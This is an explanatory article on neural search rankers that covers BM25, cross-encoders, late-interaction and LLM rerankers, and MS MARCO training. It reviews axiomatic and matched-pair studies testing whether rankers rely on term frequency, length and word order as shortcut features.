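# Lexical overlap, document length and position as shortcut features in neural search rankers

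## How search rankers turn text into a relevance score

A search engine answers a query by sorting documents by relevance score. A program called a ranker takes a query and a document and returns this score, which estimates how well the document meets the need behind the query. For decades the standard ranker was BM25, a hand-written formula that counts the words a query and a document share. Since about 2019, neural rankers, which use neural networks to compute the score, have taken over much of the work. Their main attraction is that they can match a query to a document that uses different words. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo et al., 2025) gives the example of a query for "computer" and a document about a "PC". BM25 gives that document no credit, while a neural ranker can learn that the two words are related.

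A relevance score estimates something the search engine cannot observe. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) leaves relevance to the user's judgement and treats a document's properties as statistical evidence of what that judgement would be. The gap between evidence and judgement matters because a site that earns money from visitors gains from a higher rank whether or not its pages have become more useful, so it has a reason to change whatever raises the score. Surface features, the properties of a text that a program can measure without understanding it, are the easiest to change. They include the text's lexical overlap with the query (the degree to which the two use the same words), its length, and the position of the answer within it.

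### BM25

Robertson and Walker (1994) derived the weighting behind BM25 from a statistical model of how often words recur in documents. In the form that Xu and colleagues print, the score of a document *d* for a query *q* is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\cdot\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* that occur in both the query and the document. The term frequency (TF), written *f<sub>t</sub>*, is the number of times the word occurs in the document. The document's length is |*d*|, and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. The engineer chooses the constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *b*. Robertson and Zaragoza report that values of 1.2 to 2 for *k*<sub>1</sub> and 0.5 to 0.8 for *b* work reasonably well in many settings.

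IDF is the inverse document frequency, a weight that is higher for words found in fewer documents:

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}$$

Here *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number that contain the word. With natural logarithms and a collection of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them has an IDF of about 9.2, and one found in 100,000 has an IDF of about 2.2.

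The fraction in the BM25 formula sets how many times its IDF a word adds to the score. Take *k*<sub>1</sub> = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75. In a document of average length the bracket equals 1, so one occurrence gives 2.2 / 2.2 = 1.0, two give 4.4 / 3.2 = 1.38, and five give 11 / 6.2 = 1.77. In a document twice as long the bracket rises to 1.75, and one occurrence gives only 2.2 / 3.1 = 0.71. The same arithmetic fills in the other cases:

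| Occurrences of the query word | Half the average length | Average length | Twice the average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 1.55 |

The multiplier never quite reaches 2.2, however often the word recurs. Robertson and Zaragoza call this saturation. They suppose that a document either is or is not about the concept a word denotes, and that occurrences of the word are evidence that it is. More occurrences make that conclusion safer but can't establish anything further, so the weight levels off.

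BM25's length correction is a compromise between two assumptions about why some documents are longer. If writers use more words to say the same thing, the count of each query term should be divided by the document's length. If they write more because they cover more material, it shouldn't. The parameter *b* sets the strength of the correction, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), so 0.75 is closer to the first assumption.

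A publisher can work out with a pocket calculator which changes to a page raise its BM25 score. If an average-length page uses a query word once, pasting a second copy of the page below the first doubles both the word's count and the page's length, and raises the multiplier from 1.00 to 1.07. Cutting half the page while keeping the word raises it to 1.26 instead. One use of the rare word above adds 9.2 to the score of an average-length document, whereas five uses of the common one add about 3.9. Moving a sentence from the top of the page to the bottom doesn't change the score, since the formula has no term for position. Robertson and Zaragoza note that attempts to add positional information had brought only small gains, and they suspect that for many queries a person could still judge a document's relevance after someone had scrambled its words.

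### Neural rankers

The approach that Xu and colleagues describe as learning to rank came between the formula and the neural network. From the 2000s, engineers trained models to combine long lists of hand-made features, including BM25 scores, document length and counts of matching words. The models could combine these features in complicated ways, but document length could only matter if an engineer had included it. Neural rankers take raw text, so engineers have no list of features to check.

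The cross-encoder, the most studied design since then, reads the query and the document together and outputs one score. Later cross-encoders followed the version in Nogueira and Cho's *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019). BERT is a Google language model trained on a large body of general text before it is adapted to a task. In this ranker, its input is a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) made up of an opening marker, the query, a separator, and then the passage. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of all the others, so query words and passage words can affect one another from the first layer. A small final layer turns the opening marker's vector into a probability that the passage is relevant. The ranker repeats this for every candidate passage and sorts them by probability.

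The model accepts at most 512 tokens, so Nogueira and Cho cut off any passage text beyond that limit. This is harmless for a paragraph, but in a long report, text past the cut cannot affect the score. One common remedy, which Xu and colleagues trace to 2019, is to split a document into passages, score each one, and use the highest score for the whole document.

Cross-encoders need a lot of computation because each query–document pair requires its own pass through the network. Search systems therefore use them mostly as rerankers, which reorder the candidates found by a faster first search. In the 2019 set-up, BM25 supplied 1,000 candidates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still illustrates the method with BM25 fetching 100 passages and a cross-encoder keeping ten. This matters for studies of word overlap because, if BM25 does the first search, a document that shares no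 word with the query never reaches the neural model.

An embedding model, also called a dense retriever or bi-encoder, reduces the computation needed for each search by processing the query and the document separately. It turns each into a vector, often of 768 numbers, and the score is the dot product or cosine similarity of the two vectors. The search engine can compute the document vectors in advance and look up the nearest ones when a query arrives, which makes this design fast enough for the first search. The document vectors lose detail, however, because a sentence and a ten-page article get vectors of the same size, and the network computes them without access to the query.

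Late-interaction models sit between the two. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, also process query and document separately, but they keep one vector per token. The score is

$$S(q,d)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

For each query token *q<sub>i</sub>*, the model finds the document token *d<sub>j</sub>* with the most similar vector, then adds up the similarities of these best matches. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) points out that this is close to counting words, since the sum would be the number of query tokens that appear in the document if similarity were 1 for identical tokens and 0 for all others. ColBERT uses graded similarities instead, and because BERT adjusts each vector to its context, the same word can match more or less well depending on its neighbours. The formula has no IDF or length correction, so if the trained model weighs rare words more heavily,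 it must do so inside the vectors.

Large language models (LLMs), the much bigger text-generating models behind chatbots, now serve as rerankers too. Pandit, Mahendru and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval*, sort the methods by how many documents go in at once:

- A pointwise reranker takes the query and one document. One early version had the T5 language model answer "true" or "false" and used the probability of "true" as the score.
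- A pairwise reranker takes the query and two documents and picks the better one, and the system builds a ranking from many such comparisons.
- A listwise reranker takes a batch of documents and writes out an order for them. RankGPT, which prompts GPT models this way, works through a long list in overlapping windows because the whole list may not fit in the prompt.

A listwise reranker may not score documents individually. Tests of whether it relies on surface features must then use changes in rank, which are a coarser signal than changes in score. Some newer systems also generate reasoning before they produce a score, according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026).

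Older designs are still in use. *MixLM* (2025) describes embedding models as common in production and LLM-based cross-encoders as hard to serve at large scale because of the computation they require. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) presents a physics search system that still uses a small off-the-shelf cross-encoder for its final ordering. So findings about BERT-sized rankers from 2019 to 2024 no longer describe the strongest models, but they still apply to software that people install today.

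### Training data and evaluation

Like many other cross-encoders, the one in the physics system was trained on MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of search questions and labelled passages. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) assembled about a million questions that people had typed into Bing, along with 8.8 million passages from web pages. For each question, Bing's ranker picked about ten passages, and human editors wrote an answer and marked the passages they had used.

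Training turns those marks into a lesson about scores. In the set-up that *Rank-DistiLLM* (2024) describes, the model scores a group *D* of passages for one query. The group holds one passage that an editor marked, *d*<sup>+</sup>, and several that nobody marked. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{d^+})}{\sum_{d\in D}\exp(s_d)}$$

where *s<sub>d</sub>* is the score of passage *d*. The loss falls as the marked passage pulls ahead of the rest. It depends only on the scores, so any property of the text that separates marked from unmarked passages will help to lower it, including properties no reader would care about.

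A lot therefore depends on which unmarked passages go into the group. If engineers drew them at random from 8.8 million, shared words alone would identify the marked passage most of the time, and a network could do well just by counting them. Nogueira and Cho instead took theirs from BM25's top 1,000. *Rank-DistiLLM* describes sampling seven from the top 200 of a later version of ColBERT. Such passages, known as hard negatives, already resemble the query, so overlap alone should be a less reliable guide. It can still help, because the marked passage may share more words with the query than the others do.

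The MS MARCO labels are biased because editors saw only passages that an existing search engine had selected, in ranked order. Editors did not have to mark every good passage, so Bajaj and colleagues warn that the collection probably contains unmarked correct answers. Some of these count as wrong in training. The passages average 73 words and the queries 7.5, according to *Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers* (2023). Because the passages are so short, a ranker trained only on MS MARCO gets little practice with long documents. Answers also tend to come early in the passages.

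Engineers often train a small, fast ranker to reproduce a larger model's scores instead of training it directly on human relevance labels. This technique is called distillation. *MixLM* reports that relevance labels written by LLMs now serve the same purpose. If surface features affect the larger model's scores, the smaller one learns to copy that effect.

To measure the result, researchers mostly use nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and records how well a ranker has ordered its first ten results. Human assessors give each document a grade *g*. The usual calculation adds up the grades of the top ten, discounting each by its rank *i*:

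$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

and divides the total by what the best possible order would have earned. (Another common version uses 2<sup>*g*</sup> − 1 in place of *g*, which gives more weight to the highest grades.) Suppose a query has a single relevant document. In first place it yields an nDCG@10 of 1, in third place 0.5, and in eleventh place 0.

Rau and Kamps (2022), in *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?*, used nDCG to compare BM25 with a BERT cross-encoder on a shared test from 2020. BM25 scored 0.496. The cross-encoder, reordering BM25's top 1,000, scored 0.693, and only a third of the documents in its top ten had been in BM25's top ten. This large improvement counts against the idea that the cross-encoder merely reproduces BM25. But nDCG measures how well a ranker orders documents, not why it orders them that way. If relevant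 documents in the test set share more words with the query than other documents do, a ranker that relies on shared words will score well for that reason.

### Shortcuts and legitimate evidence

A shortcut ordinarily means a pattern that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, and Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Explainable Information Retrieval* that large ranking models may learn such patterns. A narrower definition is more useful for rankers. A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts relevance in the training data and still affects the score when changing the feature makes the document no more useful. The second condition is needed because many surface features predict relevance, and a ranker is usually right to use them.

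Words shared by the query and the document are the clearest example of legitimate evidence of relevance. Robertson and Zaragoza build their framework on the assumption that query words go with relevance, which they say "turns out to be a good one". Someone who searches for a drug by name wants pages that contain the name. Length can also be legitimate evidence, because a short page that answers the question saves time, and position can be useful for a reader who gives up after the first paragraph. Researchers have formalized some of these preferences as retrieval axioms, which are rules for which of two documents a sensible ranker should prefer. So it isn't necessarily an error for a ranker's score to rise when a query word appears.

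An example ranking from Anand and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell from results alone whether a ranker relied on word matching. For the query "can you do yoga from a chair", a buying guide to yoga ball chairs ranks fourth, with a score of 9.31, and a page of chair yoga poses for older people ranks fifth, with 9.29. Both pages contain both of the important words. The guide looks like a poor answer, so one might suspect word matching, but the ranking can't show which property put it ahead of the better page.

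Agreement between rankers is not decisive either. Rau and Kamps found that their cross-encoder seldom ranked a document low when BM25 had ranked it high, and they took this as a sign that exact matching still affected its rankings. They may be right, but two rankers that both track relevance would also agree on many documents, whatever features they used. To tell a shortcut from legitimate evidence, an experimenter has to change the text and see whether the score changes, for example by adding the query words to a page about something else or lengthening a page with filler.

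The effect of an edit on a document's BM25 score can be calculated directly from the formula, without an experiment. A BERT cross-encoder computes its score using more than 100 million learned parameters, none of which is labelled "term frequency" or "length". Do the neural rankers that have replaced BM25 still use the old signals, so that a change of wording, length or order can raise a score without improving the document? If so, are those signals harder to detect than they were in BM25?

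## Testing neural rankers against retrieval axioms

Researchers can test whether neural rankers still use BM25's signals by turning those signals into general rules and checking whether a ranker's scores follow them. They had already written such rules, called retrieval axioms, to compare hand-written formulas. In tests on neural rankers, a BERT-based ranker ordered documents much better than an older formula did, yet it broke most of the axioms about as often as chance would predict. But the older formula also did no better than chance on some axioms, including one that it provably satisfies, so the tests need as much scrutiny as the ranker.

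### The axioms

Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004), in *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*, observed that effective scoring formulas tended to reward the same few properties, whatever theory their designers started from. They expressed these properties as six constraints on a formula's scores. Below, *S*(*q*, *d*) is the score of document *d* for query *q*, and *c*(*w*, *d*) is the number of times the word *w* occurs in *d*.

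The term frequency constraints, TFC1 and TFC2, apply to a query of one word and to documents of equal length. Under TFC1, the document that uses the query word more often should score higher:

$$c(w,d_1)>c(w,d_2)\;\Rightarrow\;S(q,d_1)>S(q,d_2)$$

TFC2 concerns diminishing gains. If *d*<sub>1</sub> contains the word at least once, *d*<sub>2</sub> contains it one more time, and *d*<sub>3</sub> one more time again, then the second extra occurrence should add less than the first:

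$$S(q,d_3)-S(q,d_2)<S(q,d_2)-S(q,d_1)$$

LNC1 and LNC2 concern length. Under LNC1, off-topic words should not help: if *d*<sub>2</sub> is *d*<sub>1</sub> plus one more word that isn't in the query, then

$$S(q,d_1)\ge S(q,d_2)$$

LNC2 limits how heavily a formula may penalise long documents. If *d*<sub>1</sub> consists of *k* copies of *d*<sub>2</sub> pasted end to end, it should not score lower than the single copy:

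$$|d_1|=k\,|d_2|,\;\; c(w,d_1)=k\,c(w,d_2)\text{ for every } w\;\Rightarrow\;S(q,d_1)\ge S(q,d_2)$$

The other two constraints are TDC, which favours documents containing the rarer query words, and TF-LNC, which requires extra uses of a query word to raise the score even though they lengthen the document.

Researchers have since proposed more than twenty axioms. The term proximity axiom (TP) favours documents in which the query words stand close together. If Γ(*d*, *q*) is the smallest distance between two different query words in *d*, then

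$$\Gamma(d_1,q)<\Gamma(d_2,q)\;\Rightarrow\;S(q,d_1)>S(q,d_2)$$

STMC1 extends the approach from shared words to related ones. In its original form, the query and both documents are single words, and neither document is the query word itself. With σ as a measure of similarity in meaning,

$$\sigma(q,d_1)>\sigma(q,d_2)\;\Rightarrow\;S(q,d_1)>S(q,d_2)$$

so for the query "car", a document reading "automobile" should beat one reading "banana".

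Algebra is enough to check a short formula against these rules. TFC1 requires the score to rise with term frequency, so the first derivative must be positive, and TFC2 requires the second derivative to be negative. BM25 with the constants used earlier passes both. A second occurrence raises the multiplier by 0.38, and a third adds another 0.20. BM25 also passes LNC2, since pasting in a second copy of the page raised the multiplier from 1.00 to 1.07.

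The one exception, which established the axioms' reputation, is that BM25's IDF turns negative for a word that occurs in more than half of the documents. An extra occurrence of that word then lowers the score, which violates TFC1 and most of the other constraints. Fang and colleagues predicted that BM25 would therefore do badly on queries written as full sentences, which contain many common words. On long queries of this kind over a collection of news articles, BM25's average precision (another measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1) was 0.03, and it rose to 0.30 when they swapped in an IDF that can't go negative. So for hand-written formulas, a broken axiom can point to a real fault. Fang and colleagues called the constraints necessary but not sufficient, because a formula that satisfies all of them may still rank badly.

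### From axioms to diagnostic datasets

Nobody can check algebraically whether a network with millions of parameters satisfies a retrieval axiom. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Diagnosing Neural IR Models*, Rennings, Moraes and Hauff (2019) tested rankers on examples instead. They searched a collection for pairs of documents that met an axiom's conditions, had the ranker score both, and recorded how often the scores followed the order the axiom requires. The resulting set of queries and documents is a diagnostic dataset. Building one takes no human relevance labels, because the axiom determines the expected order.

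Real documents almost never meet the axioms' conditions. Rennings and colleagues used WikiPassageQA, which holds 50,477 six-sentence passages from Wikipedia and about 4,000 questions. No pair or triple of passages satisfied the original version of any of their four axioms. They therefore extended the axioms to queries of several words and relaxed the requirement of equal length. For TFC1 this still produced only six cases, so they loosened the axiom further to require only that the first passage contain every query word at least as often as the second, and at least one query word more often. This gave them about 3.5 million cases. For LNC2 they had to create the documents themselves by pasting passages together two, three or four times.

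The rankers tested were BM25, query likelihood (QL) and four neural rankers from before BERT. QL is an older formula that scores a document by how probable the query would be as a sample of the document's words. The table gives the share of cases in which each ranker followed the axiom, and its mean average precision (MAP) on the original questions. M-TDC is a corrected version of TDC.

| Ranker | MAP | TFC1 | TFC2 | M-TDC | LNC2 |
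| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| QL | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Duet | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| DRMM | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| aNMM | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The neural rankers follow TFC1 fairly well but LNC2 badly. When Rennings and colleagues added duplicated passages to the training data, all four improved on LNC2, but none reached 50%. The group hoped such findings would help engineers repair their models. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) mentions in its summary of the field that later researchers achieved gains by adding axioms to training.

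I'd look first at BM25's row, though.

BM25's formula satisfies TFC1 whenever IDF is positive, yet BM25 scored only 0.73. Rennings and colleagues suggest that their relaxed length condition may be the cause, since they accepted any two passages in the collection as similar enough in length. That can't explain the 0.80 on LNC2, which needed no such relaxation. Negative IDF could explain both low scores, because the questions kept common words such as "the" and "of". Whatever the cause, a ranker that rewards every informative query word can still score well below 1 on one of these datasets.

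Rankers that followed the axioms more closely also did not reliably rank better. Across the six rankers, the correlation between MAP and the average axiom score was 0.44, which is not significant with so few rankers. The best of them, aNMM, scored lower than QL on all four axioms.

### DistilBERT and the nine axioms

In *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, Câmara and Hauff (2022, first presented in 2020) extended the method to nine axioms and to a cross-encoder based on DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with 66 million parameters. They trained it on a collection of 3.2 million web documents, cutting each off at 512 tokens, and had it reorder the top 100 results from QL. Its nDCG was 0.363, about 40% higher than QL's 0.263.

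They drew the test cases from the same top-100 lists, again with relaxed conditions, and made the LNC2 cases by repeating documents up to the 512-token limit. For the few cases that included a document with a human relevance label, they also counted how often the axiom put the relevant document first.

| Axiom | Test cases | Cases with a relevant document | Axiom agrees with label | QL follows axiom | DistilBERT follows axiom |
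| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFC1: more query words | 119,690 | 1,416 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| TFC2: diminishing gains | 10,682 | 17 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| M-TDC: rarer query words | 13,871 | 11 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| LNC1: off-topic words don't help | 14,481,949 | 138,399 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LNC2: duplication doesn't hurt | 7,452 | 82 | – | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| TP: query words close together | 3,010,246 | 20,559 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
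| STMC1: words related to the query | 319,579 | 19,666 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| STMC2: exact matches count at least as much as related words | 7,321,319 | 70,829 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| STMC3: words related to different query words | 217,104 | 1,626 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

Apart from LNC2, DistilBERT's figures lie between 0.39 and 0.61. Câmara and Hauff took this to mean that the model had learned nothing related to the axioms, and since it ranked so well without them, they concluded that the axioms were unsuitable for analysing BERT. The table doesn't support the further inference that BERT ignores word counts, word rarity and length, and ranks by meaning instead.

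QL scores 0.50 on LNC1, although Fang and colleagues had shown by algebra that this version of QL always satisfies it. The likely reason is that Câmara and Hauff applied the condition to real documents without adapting it. Two pages qualify if they match on the query words and some other word occurs exactly once more in the second page. Two long web pages will often qualify in both directions because, for example, one has an extra "river" and the other an extra "doctor". If the dataset includes such pairs in both directions, any ranker gets exactly half of them right. The human labels also score 0.50.

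For some axioms, a good ranker ought to fail. The proximity axiom put the relevant document first in only 18% of the labelled cases, so a ranker that followed it faithfully would have made the wrong choice in about four cases out of five. STMC1, at 44%, was slightly worse than a coin toss. (The figures for TFC2 and M-TDC rest on 17 and 11 cases, too few to say much.)

TFC1 is harder to dismiss because its order matched the human labels 91% of the time. DistilBERT followed it in only 61% of cases, but that figure covers all the TFC1 cases, while the 91% covers only those with a document marked as relevant, about one in 85. In the rest, neither document is marked, so swapping them leaves nDCG unchanged, and training gives the model no reason to rank one above the other. Câmara and Hauff don't report how often DistilBERT followed TFC1 in the labelled cases, which would be a better comparison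 with the 91%.

Real documents also differ in far more than the number of query words. Suppose a ranker adds exactly one point to the score for an extra query word, every time. Suppose too that all the other differences between two pages shift the gap between their scores by a random amount, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The page with the extra word then wins with probability

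$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{3.6}\right)\approx 0.61$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This ranker never fails to reward the word, and it still gets DistilBERT's score. The numbers are invented, but they show why 61% can't separate a ranker that ignores term frequency from one that weighs it along with much else.

Other evidence suggests that neural rankers rely on term matching. Anand and colleagues describe an experiment in which Qiao and others deleted words from documents one at a time and tracked how a BERT ranker's score changed. A few words accounted for most of the score, and they were often words that also appeared in the query. Câmara and Hauff themselves suspected that term matching was one of DistilBERT's key features.

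The model's semantic results have a similar problem. When Câmara and Hauff grouped the test queries by how many of their words appeared in the relevant document, DistilBERT beat QL in all three groups, and by a wide margin where few words matched. A ranker that couldn't match related meanings would be very unlikely to do this, yet DistilBERT scored 0.50 on STMC1. Câmara and Hauff measured relatedness by averaging word vectors that ignore context, and they suggest that this similarity may differ from the kind BERT computes.

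The paper's results for LNC2 are inconsistent. DistilBERT ranks 6% of the cases correctly in the text, or about 450, but the results table gives 0.00, which would mean fewer than 40. On either figure, the model nearly always scored the duplicated document lower than the original. This is the clearest behavioural finding in the study, because the two documents contain the same words in the same proportions. DistilBERT's score does respond to repetition or length, but in the opposite direction from the axiom. This may not be a fault, since Fang and colleagues had set redundancy aside when they wrote LNC2, and readers gain nothing from repeated text.

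### Explaining rankings with many axioms at once

If rankers weigh many signals together, testing one axiom at a time will miss some of what they do. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) traced BM25-like signals inside a cross-encoder in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*. They attribute the earlier failures to testing axioms separately, not to the axioms themselves. Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021) had already tried combining axioms in *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*.

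They took 20 axioms, counting variants, and turned each into a function that compares two documents and returns 1 if the first should rank higher, −1 if the second should, and 0 if the axiom doesn't apply. They then trained a random forest, a model that pools the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from these 20 numbers which document a given ranker had put first. The explanation's fidelity is the share of unseen pairs the forest predicts correctly, and guessing would give 0.5. The table gives the results for forests trained separately for each query.

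| Collection | Older formulas | Neural rankers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust04, mostly news articles | TF-IDF 0.66, BM25 0.75, PL2 0.78 | MP-COS 0.67, DRMM 0.68, PACRR-DRMM 0.72 |
| MS MARCO web documents | TF-IDF 0.60, PL2 0.63, BM25 0.64 | DAI-MAXP 0.59, BERT-3S 0.61 |

The two BERT rankers, both in the bottom row, are hard to explain with axioms. So is BM25, which has a fidelity of 0.64 on the same documents even though its formula is simple. Low fidelity is therefore not evidence that a ranker doesn't use BM25's signals. Völske and colleagues traced part of the problem to the axioms' conditions. Even after they allowed document lengths to differ by 10%, the term frequency axioms applied to only about 7% of the Robust04 pairs and LNC1 to about 9%. For most pairs, the forest had no direct information about the features that BM25 uses most.

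The forests predicted the order of two documents fairly well when a ranker scored them very differently and poorly when the scores were close, for both old formulas and neural rankers. Close scores are common near the top of a ranking, where the order matters most to a searcher. For the query "piracy", the forest reproduced 82% of DRMM's choices, but the successes came from pairs further down the ranking, and the axioms poorly matched the order of the top ten. DRMM's first seven results were about copied software, music and television, whereas the assessors wanted piracy at sea, and no axiom about word counts could have distinguished the two meanings.

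In a further experiment, Völske and colleagues gave the forest the preferences of two older formulas as extra inputs. Fidelity for the remaining older formula rose above 99%, but for the neural rankers it rose only moderately. So the older formulas share signals that the 20 axioms, as implemented, fail to capture, and the neural rankers also depend on something else. The forest can't show what that is, and its results can be misleading. For PL2, which counts only exact matches, two of the three most useful axioms at large score differences were versions of STMC1, which rewards related words, presumably because documents with many related words also tend to contain the query words.

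### What a failed test can establish

*Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2024) later tested BM25 and five neural rankers on both real and constructed document pairs, using a collection of arguments from debate websites. On real pairs from the top 50 results, BM25 followed TFC1 in 61.6% of cases and the neural rankers in 59.2% to 61.1%. BM25 followed LNC1 in 37.8% of cases, less often than all five neural rankers, although it is not less sensitive to length than they are. When Thakur and colleagues tested LNC2 by pasting copies of a document together, so that the two documents in a pair differed only in the property under test, BM25 followed the axiom 99.6% of the time and the neural rankers between 35.2% and 75.3%.

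A failure on real pairs shows that the axiom alone doesn't determine the ranker's order, but it can't show that the property has no effect on the score. Before interpreting a failure, one should check that a formula known to obey the axiom passes the same test. A pass is also ambiguous, because a ranker that always put the relevant document first would follow TFC1 in 91% of Câmara and Hauff's labelled cases even if it didn't count words.

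*Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) reports that the orderings of three LLM rerankers correlate only weakly with BM25's, with a Kendall's tau between 0.19 and 0.41. Leaving ties aside, that means they agree with BM25 on roughly 60% to 70% of pairs. These rerankers don't just reproduce BM25, but the correlation doesn't show whether adding a query word to a page would make them rank it higher.

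A failure on an edited pair is stronger evidence than a failure on an unedited pair, because the edit caused the change in score. The axiom may still be the wrong standard, as it arguably is for duplicated pages.

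## Varying term frequency, length and word order in matched pairs

A ranker's response to word counts, length or word order is easier to see when the two texts it compares match in some other respect, such as relevance. *ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) ran tests of this kind on eleven rankers, most built on BERT, T5 or another language model of that generation. The BERT and T5 rankers preferred passages with more query words, though less consistently than BM25. When the word counts were equal, they still often picked the more relevant passage. On the study's main test set, adding a sentence that didn't answer the query tended to raise their scores but not BM25's. LLM rerankers have since outperformed rankers of this size.

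### How ABNIRML scores a preference

Each test consists of many samples, and each sample has a query and two texts. The first text, *d*<sub>1</sub>, has more of the property under test. The ranker scores both, and the sample counts as

$$\text{eff}(q,d_1,d_2)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } S(q,d_1)-S(q,d_2)>\delta\\ -1 & \text{if } S(q,d_1)-S(q,d_2)<-\delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold δ discards score differences too small to reorder results. Rankers score on different scales, so MacAvaney and colleagues set δ for each ranker at the median score gap between neighbouring results in its top ten. A change of that size would swap two neighbours about half the time. The average over all samples runs from −1 to +1, and a positive average means the ranker tends to score texts higher when they have more of the property.

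Different patterns can produce the same average. A ranker gets +0.40 if it clearly prefers *d*<sub>1</sub> in 40% of the samples and scores the rest about equally, or if it prefers *d*<sub>1</sub> in 70% and *d*<sub>2</sub> in 30%. Even an average near zero can come from strong preferences. On one test, the BERT-based ranker EPIC averaged +0.08, with 1,321 positive and 1,129 negative samples out of 2,501.

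The pairs came from three kinds of source:

- **Real passages.** Human assessors had graded MS MARCO passages for 43 queries, about 215 per query. MacAvaney and colleagues measured each passage's relevance grade, length, term frequency and overlap, then picked pairs that were equal on one measure and differed on another.
- **Edited text.** They changed a passage, for example by shuffling its words, and compared the result with the original.
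- **Borrowed datasets.** They took pairs of texts that other researchers had collected for other purposes, such as news articles and their summaries, and supplied a query for each pair.

In this study, a passage has a higher term frequency than the other passage if it contains at least one query word more often and no query word less often. Overlap is the share of a passage's words that are query words. Both measures ignore very common words such as "the".

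The table gives the main results. In it, BERT is a cross-encoder that follows Nogueira and Cho's design, and the T5 rankers are two sizes of the pointwise reranker that outputs "true" or "false".

| Property of the preferred text | BM25 | BERT | T5-base | T5-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More query words, same relevance | +0.88 | +0.41 | +0.38 | +0.42 |
| More query words, same length | +1.00 | +0.54 | +0.51 | +0.53 |
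| More relevant, same query words | −0.03 | +0.34 | +0.43 | +0.53 |
| Longer, same relevance | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Longer, same query words | −0.14 | −0.09 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Longer, same overlap | +0.51 | +0.20 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Words shuffled | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.65 | −0.76 |
| Non-relevant sentence added | −0.03 | +0.26 | +0.33 | +0.27 |

An earlier version of the study, *ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020), tested a single T5 ranker and set the threshold on different queries. In that version, T5 scored +0.40 for more query words at the same relevance and +0.41 for higher relevance with the same query words. BERT's scores on these two tests were the same in both versions.

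### Query words, relevance and length

BM25's results suggest that the matching works. When two passages have the same length and one has more query words, BM25 always prefers that one, as its formula requires. When the passages have the same relevance grade but may differ in length, its preference falls only to +0.88. BERT and T5 score about half that, which is still well above zero, so term frequency predicts which of two passages they will rank higher. Two other neural designs, ColBERT (+0.39) and the embedding model ANCE (+0.35), behave much the same way.

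It doesn't follow that term frequency is a shortcut for these models. The assessors used only four grades and judged 56% of the passages non-relevant, so most pairs with equal grades are two passages that don't answer the query. One of the two may still be closer to the topic and therefore use more of the query's words. A ranker that judged closeness to the topic perfectly would then also seem to prefer higher term frequency.

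There is clearer evidence that neural rankers do more than count words. When two passages contain the same query words equally often, BM25 can separate them only by length, and it does no better than chance at finding the more relevant one. BERT scores +0.34 and T5-large +0.53. Even SBERT, an embedding model trained to compare sentences rather than rank search results, scores +0.25.

Length seems to matter little when both passages contain each query word equally often. The eleven rankers score between −0.15 and +0.06, where a positive score means a preference for the longer passage. However, BM25 scores only −0.14, even though its formula always gives the longer passage the lower score (as long as IDF is positive). Without the threshold it would score −1.00, but most of its length penalties are too small to change the order of results. A score near zero for BERT or T5 could likewise come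 from a small but steady preference. The effect was larger on ANTIQUE, a second collection of 200 open-ended questions, where BM25 scored −0.47, BERT −0.13 and T5-large +0.19. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) cites later evidence that embedding models favour short passages.

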